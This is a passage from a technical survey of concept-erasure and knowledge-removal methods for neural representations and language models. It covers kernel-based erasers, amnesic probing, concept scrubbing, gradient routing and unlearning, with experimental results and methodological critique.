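The kernelised erasure described earlier protects one set of features of the original vectors, so a classifier can still find the attribute by applying new nonlinear functions to the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, apply the test to the eraser's output instead. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders to minimise

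HSIC(z, a) − τ₁ HSIC(z, x) − τ₂ HSIC(z, x′) − τ₃ HSIC(z, y).

Here x′ is the current encoder's input and y is the task label. The weights τ control how strongly each term preserves information. Without task labels, the last term disappears. The terms for x and x′ are useful even with task labels, because HSIC adds up many patterns of dependence and training may lose the weak ones. A pattern that is weak in relation to y may be stronger in relation to x or x′.

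Each round has two steps:

1. Train a new encoder with one hidden layer for about 25 to 30 updates on this objective.
2. Solve an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with x, x′ and y but not with the attribute. Their values become the next encoder's input.

When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without these rounds, accuracy in predicting both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete.

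They tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, with dialect as the attribute and sentiment or mentions as the task. For each erased representation, they trained ten nonlinear probes and reported the highest accuracy. On vectors from BERT fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method left probe accuracy 12 points above chance for mentions, 13 for sentiment and 14 for the biographies. On frozen BERT, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points, in the same order. Obliviator reduced probe accuracy to about chance in every case.

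Using task labels, Obliviator removed dialect with little loss of mention or sentiment accuracy. Removing gender from the biographies reduced task accuracy more for BERT and GPT-2 than for the newer Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B. With profession labels, fully erasing gender on DeepSeek reduced accuracy only mildly.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models separating gender and profession better. But these models' vectors also have more components (2,048 and 4,096, compared with BERT's 768), and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

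The results also depend on the data. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly dialect was associated with sentiment. In the 80% setting, 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy as erasure progressed.

| Dialect accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
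| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to biased estimates of HSIC, but some of it would occur even with a perfect estimate. When the true rates are 80% and 20%, the earlier argument about unequal label proportions implies that a classifier reading fully independent vectors has error rates on the two groups that sum to at least 60%. Its average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 70%, however clearly the original vectors encoded sentiment.

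One of their tests also shows that a failed probe can easily be mistaken for successful erasure. After they trained a deeper single encoder, neural probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine (a kernel-based classifier) still reached about 80% accuracy. The encoder had left the information in a form the neural probes could not learn. After Obliviator's second step reduced the vectors' dimension, neural probes reached similar accuracy.

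### Density matching with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a simpler eraser. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible, an approach called density matching. It measures the difference between two groups with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (mean similarity within group 1) + (mean similarity within group 2) − 2 · (mean similarity between groups).

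For two equally common groups, this is four times the HSIC calculated above, so both methods look for the same kind of dependence.

The projection is P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns. Gradient descent minimises the MMD plus a penalty on columns that are not orthonormal. Because the result only approximates a projection, a final step replaces it with the nearest exact projection. The rank r is the number of dimensions that remain, so lowering it removes more information. A cascaded version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because matching distributions with a kernel tended to leave strong linear signals.

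The table gives the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers on the biographies, using BERT vectors with 768 components.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, rank 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

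Reducing the rank from 150 to 50 lowered gender accuracy by less than two points and profession accuracy by more than eleven. At rank 250, profession accuracy was 70.1%. There is no single best rank, and Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest choosing the largest one that keeps leakage within a given limit.

The description length of the gender labels was 237,000 bits after FaRM and 192,000 after cascaded LEOPARD at rank 150. By this measure, gender was easier to extract after LEOPARD, even though the final probe was less accurate.

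On the tweets, LEOPARD did worse than both earlier methods. At rank 15, the cascaded version left dialect accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for both FaRM and KRaM. A projection can be too simple for an attribute that the vectors encode nonlinearly. For example, if posts in dialect A lie on a circle of radius 1, those in dialect B lie on a circle of radius 2, and the angle encodes the topic, then projecting onto any line still leaves dialect B more spread out. A projection can hide the dialect only by removing both dimensions. Dividing each vector by its length would hide the dialect completely and keep the topic.

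Saillenfest and Lemberger chose a projection because it preserves distances within the remaining subspace and because it cannot be undone. They object that FaRM and KRaM learn invertible functions, which become nearly non-invertible only through training.

### A conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, return to the design of Fader Networks, in which a decoder receives the attribute separately. They replace the adversary with HSIC and minimise

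(mean squared error of reconstructing x from z and a) + λ · HSIC(z, a).

The reconstruction term follows from the limit on utility. For a deterministic encoder whose codes are independent of the attribute,

I(z; x) = H(x | a) − H(x | z, a).

If the decoder can reconstruct x perfectly from z and a, the last term is zero and the code keeps as much information as the limit allows. In the eight-word example, the code is the pair's number, and the decoder can recover the word from that number and the gender.

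The theorem builds on an earlier result by Shaham and colleagues about autoencoders that receive one known factor, and makes the same assumptions about the data. One assumption is that the rest of the content, u, is independent of a. For a finite set of vectors, this is equivalent to the requirement of equal group frequencies, because each group must be a relabelled copy of the same u. The groups with frequencies of 50/50 and 75/25 violate this requirement, so no deterministic encoder can achieve both perfect reconstruction and independence for them.

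Simai and colleagues state that the theorem describes the ideal solution and does not show that training finds it. They also prove that when reconstruction is imperfect, the mean squared error in recovering u is at most L² times the reconstruction error, provided that u never changes by more than L times the change in x.

To test the independence assumption, they simulated content with three numbers and made the attribute depend increasingly on the first. A probe for the attribute stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became harder to recover as its link to the attribute grew. This loss is desirable, since keeping all of the first number would have revealed the attribute.

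On the biographies, the autoencoder used no profession labels but kept more profession information than Obliviator at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without those labels.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
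| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On tweets labelled for mentions, it only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. For each method, Simai and colleagues reported the one of five training runs with the best trade-off, so all these results are somewhat optimistic.

Simai and colleagues attribute this advantage to a flaw in Obliviator's objective, which measures preserved information with HSIC. They prove that, for fixed Gaussian kernels, two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC but different mutual information. HSIC can also change when mutual information doesn't. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the code is z = s · x. The code contains 1 bit of information about x at any nonzero scale s. But if the kernel for z is exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two codes, and the kernel for x is the product of two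 values, HSIC falls from 0.32 at s = 1 to 0.005 at s = 0.1. Maximising HSIC can therefore favour codes that suit the kernel over codes that keep more information. Obliviator normalises its vectors, but this doesn't remove the problem in general.

HSIC is a better guide for erasure, because zero HSIC and zero mutual information both mean independence. But the same example shows that a small HSIC does not guarantee small leakage. If x were the attribute, it could be recovered completely from the code at s = 0.1. The autoencoder rescales every code to length 1 before computing HSIC, so shrinking the whole vector cannot lower HSIC, but shrinking one component relative to the others still could.

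Statistical tests confirmed that the codes retained some dependence on dialect. Simai and colleagues tested for independence in 20 separate samples of held-out tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, no test rejected independence for either task. With 5,000 tweets, independence was rejected in 13 tests for mentions and 10 for sentiment. For the original BERT vectors, all 20 tests rejected it with only 1,000 tweets. A nearest-neighbour probe also predicted dialect from the codes with 57.3% accuracy on the mention data, compared with 52.9% for a neural probe.

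### A separate invertible map for each group

Another way to erase a concept perfectly is to map each group's vectors to the same distribution. If one invertible function turns the vectors of dialect A into a standard Gaussian, and another does the same for dialect B, the results are independent of dialect and no information is lost within each dialect. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) develops this idea for continuous vectors, where matching the groups does not require equal frequencies.

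In the simplest case, each vector is a single number with variance 1, and its mean is 1 in dialect A and −1 in dialect B. Subtracting 1 from the A values and adding 1 to the B values gives both groups the same distribution. Applying A's map and then the inverse of B's map turns an A vector into a counterfactual B vector, an estimate of what the vector would have been in the other dialect. For example, A's map takes 1.5 to 0.5, and the inverse of B's map takes 0.5 to −0.5.

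But this solution is not unique. A standard Gaussian is symmetric, so reversing the sign of the erased B values leaves their distribution unchanged but makes −1.5 the counterfactual of 1.5. With more components, any rotation of one group's erased vectors also works, so there are infinitely many perfect erasers that preserve the same amount of information. This ambiguity is the continuous version of the 24 word pairings, and it is why a viewpoint could be reversed when transferred between cars.

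MUtE selects a solution by building the maps in small steps. Each round applies the same rotation to all the vectors, then reshapes each component separately within each group to follow a standard Gaussian. The first round aligns the groups' medians, so counterfactuals mostly differ from the originals by a shift between the group centres. Such a shift is plausible because language models often encode concepts as directions. The method needs 70 to 150 rounds on real data but no gradient training.

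The eraser uses a classifier to predict each vector's group and applies the map for that group. When the groups overlap, the classifier gets some vectors wrong. In the example with means 1 and −1, the best classifier assigns positive numbers to A and is right 84% of the time. An A vector at −0.5 then gets the B map and moves to 0.5 instead of −1.5. After erasure, a probe can still predict the dialect with 64% accuracy. If the means were 2.5 and −2.5, the classifier would be right 99.4% of the time and the probe only about 51%.

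Further rounds can remove some of this leakage. On synthetic data, Saillenfest used 20 rounds to reduce a probe's accuracy from 81% to chance. But misclassified vectors still ended up in the wrong places, and their counterfactuals moved roughly opposite to the intended direction. Saillenfest proves that misclassification slows or reverses the approach to a Gaussian, and limits this effect by keeping the estimated density above zero.

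On the biographies, probes predicted gender with 53.2% accuracy and profession with 70.2% after erasure with MUtE. In the same comparison, profession accuracy was much lower with FaRM (55.4%) and KRaM (51.2%). On the tweets, MUtE reduced dialect accuracy to 50.2%, but sentiment accuracy was 71.0%, about two points lower than with FaRM or KRaM. These probes were less demanding than those Akbari and colleagues used.

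Saillenfest also converted counterfactual vectors back into text. When the method changed the gender of short biographies, 85% of the gendered words in the output matched the new gender, compared with 65% for the better of two linear methods. The text also changed more in other ways. For example, one rewritten biography placed a college in South Carolina instead of Pennsylvania.

### Comparison with trained adversaries

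The table compares the four newer methods on removing gender from frozen BERT vectors of the biographies without using profession labels. Obliviator and the autoencoder were tested with the same probes, but the figures for LEOPARD and MUtE come from separate tests, so small differences from those two mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | What would guarantee independence |
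|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | HSIC of exactly zero |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% | MMD of exactly zero |
| Conditional autoencoder, λ = 5 | 54.7% | 72.3% | HSIC of exactly zero |
| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% | A perfect classifier and enough rounds |

Kernel methods are more stable than a trained adversary because they compute the dependence afresh for every batch. The encoder cannot reduce its loss by rotating its code or swapping the classes, as it could when Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had to relearn after each change. Training also minimises one loss instead of pitting two networks with opposing objectives against each other, so it cannot cycle between them. It can still end in a poor solution, as it did with Obliviator's single encoder.

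HSIC and MMD with a Gaussian kernel give a stronger guarantee than a trained adversary in one respect. If either is exactly zero, no classifier can recover the concept, whereas an adversary's failure shows only that this adversary failed. But these values can only be estimated from samples. In the earlier code with 30 components, where dialect A corresponds to an even number of −1s, HSIC with the kernel exp(−d²/4) is about 10⁻¹⁵. Random variation in an estimate from 10,000 posts is around 3 · 10⁻⁸, millions of times larger, so the estimate would miss this dependence, as a neural network probably would too.

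The reduction in computation is less clear. An exact kernel calculation compares every pair of vectors in a batch, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size. Obliviator and the autoencoder avoid this by approximating the kernel with random features. Simai and colleagues found that the autoencoder took 549 seconds on the BERT biographies and Obliviator took 1,506. But Akbari and colleagues had reported 483 seconds for Obliviator on an older graphics card, so the difference may depend on the implementation. In their comparison, FaRM took 535 seconds and KRaM took 3,279 at their slower settings.

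Removing the last traces of a concept takes the most time. On fine-tuned BERT with profession labels, Obliviator needed about 5 minutes to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to reduce it to chance. MUtE avoids gradient training but is slower to apply, and took 18.7 seconds to process about 98,000 biographies. A neural network trained to imitate MUtE took 2.1 seconds and gave similar results.

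## Removing and isolating information inside language models

The erasers in the last two sections mostly changed exported vectors after the encoder had produced them, so anyone who received the vectors could use only the information that was left. For example, when Akbari and colleagues erased gender from DeepSeek 7B's vectors, they tested classifiers trained on those vectors, not text that the model wrote.

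A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors at each layer, so later layers can restore information that an edit removed. Suppose an edit removes each word's own part of speech, such as noun or verb, from that word's vector. In "she poured the water", the vector for "the" still indicates that a noun will probably follow, and the next attention layer can copy this information to the vector for "water".

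Later layers can also rebuild an attribute from what a linear eraser leaves behind. LEACE leaves the earlier two-component code unchanged. Each component of that code is 1 or −1, and their signs match only for dialect A. The next layer can compute |z₁ + z₂| − 1 with only two hidden units. This value is 1 for dialect A and −1 for dialect B, so a linear classifier can identify the dialect from it.

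An edit to the vectors lasts only while the editing code runs, and anyone who has the model's weights can leave that code out. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) defines concept erasure in language models as a persistent change to the weights, after which the model no longer reliably generates knowledge about a subject such as Harry Potter. This goal differs from hiding a label such as gender and needs different methods.

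### Document vectors without their source

Erasing attributes is easier in exported vectors, where it already has practical uses. Search programs often compare two documents by the dot product of their vectors, which mixes content with language and source. Suppose content contributes 0.5 to the similarity of two summaries if they describe the same court case, and 0.1 if they describe different cases. If German adds 0.5 along some direction and French subtracts 0.5, language contributes 0.25 for two texts in the same language and −0.25 for two in different languages. A search using a German summary then gives a similarity of 0.25 for the French summary of the same case, but 0.35 for a German summary of another case, so it returns the wrong document.

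Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from ten embedding models to remove information about each text's source or language. They fitted the erasers on the same documents they later searched or clustered, without using topic labels or matching pairs. In the table, the clustering score is the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. The search score is the share of searches whose first result was the matching document.

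| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering bills and newspaper articles | GIST-small | 38.0% | 54.9% |
| Clustering bills and newspaper articles | E5-base | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Matching US case summaries from two websites | E5-base | 37.1% | 73.7% |
| Matching German and French case summaries | E5-base | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Matching German and French case summaries | MiniLM | 0.8% | 3.0% |

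The last row shows that a model cannot gain knowledge of a language through erasure. Search improved most where a single direction accounted for a large share of the variation between vectors. In the German and French summaries, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

To check whether the erasers damaged the vectors for other purposes, Fan and colleagues applied two of them to unrelated search and similarity tests on legal texts and news. Average performance did not fall. But the method needs source labels and enough documents per source. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a few articles. Huang and colleagues had earlier used LEACE to remove language information, in 2024, with mixed results in multilingual search. Fan and colleagues suggest that matching a short query to a long document may benefit less from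 erasure than matching two documents.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property that probes can find in its vectors. It removes the property and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test on BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. They rejected gradient reversal because it retrains the encoder, and they wanted to study the original model. Their procedure has four steps:

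1. Train a linear probe to confirm that BERT's vectors contain the property.
2. Apply INLP until a new linear classifier does hardly better than guessing the most common class.
3. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how much its accuracy falls.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and compare the damage.

The random directions are needed because any large edit can make predictions worse. A further control restores the property by attaching the true label to each projected vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the earlier drop.

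| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
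| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94% because in this version it could see the words it was predicting. When the words were hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.6%. The results of both versions indicate that BERT uses part of speech to predict words.

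Probes easily detected phrase boundaries, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions of visible words. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, although six cases are too few to rule one out. They removed the information after BERT's last layer, so earlier layers may still have used phrase boundaries.

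The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker. BERT's vectors have 768 components, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything in them. Restoring the dependency labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information.

### More precise removal

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on the first three properties. Mean Projection and LEACE removed at most one direction per class (41, 45 and 12 directions, respectively, for the three properties), while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240. Each cell in the table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing equally many random directions.

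| Property removed | INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7%, 4.7% | 79.5%, 94.0% | 86.8%, 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6%, 4.9% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0%, 90.2% | 86.9%, 94.1% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

In two of the three INLP tests, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions chosen to erase the property, so those tests provide no evidence that BERT uses it. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than the control. Restoring the labels also raised accuracy to about 97% in every case.

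The new results support the claim that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller than in 2020. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original experiment but by only 4 with LEACE. Dependency had seemed the most important property, but with either newer method the 45 parts of speech mattered more. Incomplete removal is unlikely to explain the smaller effects, because after either method linear probes were at most about three points more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

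The removal method also affects where in the network a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so its peak at layer 6 may only show where BERT is most sensitive to large edits.

### Concept scrubbing

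Editing one layer leaves every other layer free to use or recompute the property. Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced together with LEACE, therefore erases it at every layer. One cannot fit all the erasers on the original model and then switch them on together, because an edit at the first layer changes the vectors that every later layer produces. Concept scrubbing fits the erasers in order:

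1. Run a large sample of text through the model as far as the first layer's input.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to these vectors and apply it.
3. Pass the erased vectors through the layer.
4. Fit the next eraser to the vectors that come out, and continue to the last layer.

Storing every token's vectors between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in their experiments. Recomputing them each time saves that space, but total computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

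Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA models and four Pythia models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and tested them on as many again, with part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. A rise of 1 bit means the model assigns each byte half as much probability as before, on average. SAL is the generalisation of Mean Projection from the comparison with SPLINCE.

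| Model | Original | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
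| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. Removing equally many random directions at every layer hardly changed the loss, which supports this in part. But this control matches only the number of directions removed, not the size of the edit. There are fewer than 20 parts of speech, so fewer than 20 directions are removed from LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional vectors. Random directions would contain on average less than 0.5% of a vector's squared length, while the directions that encode part of speech may contain much more. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that account for as much of the vectors' variation as the part-of-speech directions do.

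Some of the increase must be general damage. The last column shows the loss of a model that ignores context and guesses tokens by their frequency. Guessing this way requires no information about parts of speech, so a model that had adapted to losing that information could do at least as well. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE, probably because their layers were receiving combinations of values that had never occurred in training. The scrubbed LLaMA models did better than token frequencies, so they still used context.

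SAL and LEACE both remove the linear information about part of speech, but LLaMA 7B's loss rose by 2.55 bits with SAL and by 1.04 with LEACE. Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the importance of part of speech if they had used only SAL. LEACE may also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one. On the other hand, the results could understate the model's reliance on part of speech, because each layer can still use nonlinear traces of it.

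It is also unclear what a word without a part of speech would be. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' decisions, uses LEACE to estimate a concept's effect only in its disease-detection data, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for attributes such as gender and occupation, where the alternative to one value is another value. By the same reasoning, the alternative to a noun is another part of speech, so one can ask what a model would predict if the noun were a verb.

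### Readable information and behaviour

Erasers can make a property harder to read in larger models too, but this does not show how the models would then behave. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) studied seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. New linear probes detected the traits with an average accuracy of 89.3%. Removing one direction with LEACE lowered this to 66.3%, and removing 20 with INLP lowered it to 66.9%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

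The probes probably stayed above chance because Razdan and Balamurugan fitted each eraser on only 120 examples and tested it on different ones. They generated no text after erasure, and lower probe accuracy alone does not show whether the erased models would have been less sycophantic.

A second experiment in the same work did generate text, using a different edit that stretched the vectors around a trait's average, with or without a fitted matrix that slightly weakened some directions. Both versions are invertible, so a refitted linear probe can read the same information from either. Adding the matrix changed 285 of 480 responses without removing any of that information, though the average strength of the traits did not change consistently.

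Conversely, a model can stop producing something that its vectors still represent. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) first studied this in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable ways of writing each hidden symbol. In the main experiment, pretraining used six ways per symbol and fine-tuning used only three.

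The share of deleted forms in the model's output quickly fell from half to almost zero. To test whether the model could still interpret them, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted form in the context with a deleted equivalent. The model's internal vectors stayed nearly the same, and it could still predict the continuation. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. With the Adam optimiser, each update has a size of about the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps pointing in one direction, the weights move a distance of about ηt in t steps. If its direction is random, the updates partly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. At a third of the learning rate, directed change takes three times as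 long and random drift nine times as long. The experiments followed this pattern, with the number of steps scaling with 1/η for the change in output and 1/η² for the loss of internal representations.

They found a similar sequence in an eight-layer transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only afterwards. If French text returned to the training data before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered the language immediately, but relearning was much harder later. In two Qwen coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this delay between the change in output and the change in representations appeared only in some cases.

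Fine-tuning also changes some layers much more than others. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured changes in the vectors of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change increased towards the output. None of these runs was meant to remove information, but if fine-tuning for removal follows the same pattern, a probe on an early layer may still find information that no longer appears in the output.

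### Gradient routing

Because it is hard to remove knowledge from a trained model, another approach controls where the model stores knowledge during training. The simplest precaution is to leave unwanted texts out of the training data, but this requires reliable labels for enormous collections. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that has to discard more than 8% of the training data to find 98% of the relevant texts. More than half of what it discards is harmless.

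Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on the unwanted texts but confines what it learns from them to a small set of parameters, which developers can delete afterwards. Like gradient reversal, the method changes gradients during training, but it sets some of them to zero instead of reversing them. It doesn't train a second network to detect the knowledge, so it avoids the cycling that can occur in adversarial training.

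Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. In every layer, it reserves one attention head and 64 hidden units for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label of each text:

- For text labelled as unwanted, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- For text labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
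- For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The original method blocked gradients at the activations of some layers, which also altered the gradients of other parameters. The newer version blocks only the parameter updates, and does so in every layer.

The first test used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the final model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This ratio fell as they increased the model from 8 to 64 million parameters.

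The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved parameters soon specialise in Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text then changes mainly these parameters, even though its updates aren't restricted to them. With filtering, every Spanish text that the filter misses trains the whole model. However, the method made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data after 80% of its training.

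The second test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with masking predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data. Its general performance fell by as much as it would have with 5% to 6% less training computation.

Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on biology again and measured how much text the models needed to match one that had never lost its knowledge of biology. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its vectors for unwanted text.

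| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking thus resisted relearning about as well as never training on the subject. All these tests measure how well a model predicts text. The remaining vectors may still reveal that a text is about biology, so the method removes knowledge of a subject without making the representation independent of it. The method also offers no protection if a user supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

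### Several removable modules

A developer may want some users to have access to knowledge that others should not. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend gradient routing to this case with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Beside the main feedforward network in each layer, they add a small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

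h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the main network and each mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a single model can provide 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects.

Text on virology, for instance, passes through the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the shared parameters in only some batches, half of them in the 800-million-parameter model. Ordinary text always updates the shared parameters, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the modules do not disturb general performance.

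Roland and colleagues compare their models with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts it as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. On short stories about different topics, a 26-million-parameter version scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on, while separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic, it scored 0.61 with that topic's module off, compared with 0.65 for filtering. These last two scores are far from zero because general knowledge of English helps to predict any story.

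The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM performed nearly as well as filtering the training data, both at keeping information and at removing it. Filtering required a separate training run for each of five combinations of subjects, whereas GRAM required only one run in total. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters of the feedforward networks.

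When all the data was labeled, a simpler method worked about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and adds a small adapter for each subject. But switching on several adapters at once generally made performance worse, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. With half the data unlabeled, it scored 0.60 on removed subjects (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

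To test whether an attacker could recover a removed subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 0.5 million tokens of text on that subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to give uncertain answers lost most of its effect. This test is much weaker than Shilov and colleagues', which continued for up to 92 million tokens.

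The largest test covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and its performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of ordinary training as the models grew. There was only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the evidence is weaker at those sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep was unexpectedly high, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their training settings. They did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning, which most deployed models undergo.

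### Adversarial losses on language models

The text encoders trained adversarially in earlier sections were mostly small recurrent networks, or BERT and RoBERTa, whose base versions have 110 and 125 million parameters. Newly trained probes often recovered the attribute even after the adversary could no longer predict it.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) formulates unlearning as a minimax problem and applies it to language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, PRISM, first trains a probe to separate unwanted from harmless text using the vectors from one layer of the language model. To make the probe more robust, PRISM also trains it on vectors shifted slightly in the direction that most increases its error. PRISM then freezes the probe and trains the language model so that the probe classifies unwanted text as harmless.

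The minimax part concerns the weights. If ℓ is the loss that rewards forgetting, PRISM solves

min (θ) max (δ) ℓ(θ + δ), with the length of δ at most ρ.

The shift δ represents a small weight change that an attacker might make by further training. For small ρ, the worst shift follows the gradient g of ℓ, so the objective is approximately ℓ(θ) + ρ‖g‖. PRISM therefore favours weights in flat regions of the loss, so that small changes do not easily undo the forgetting. A final adjustment removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with retaining other knowledge.

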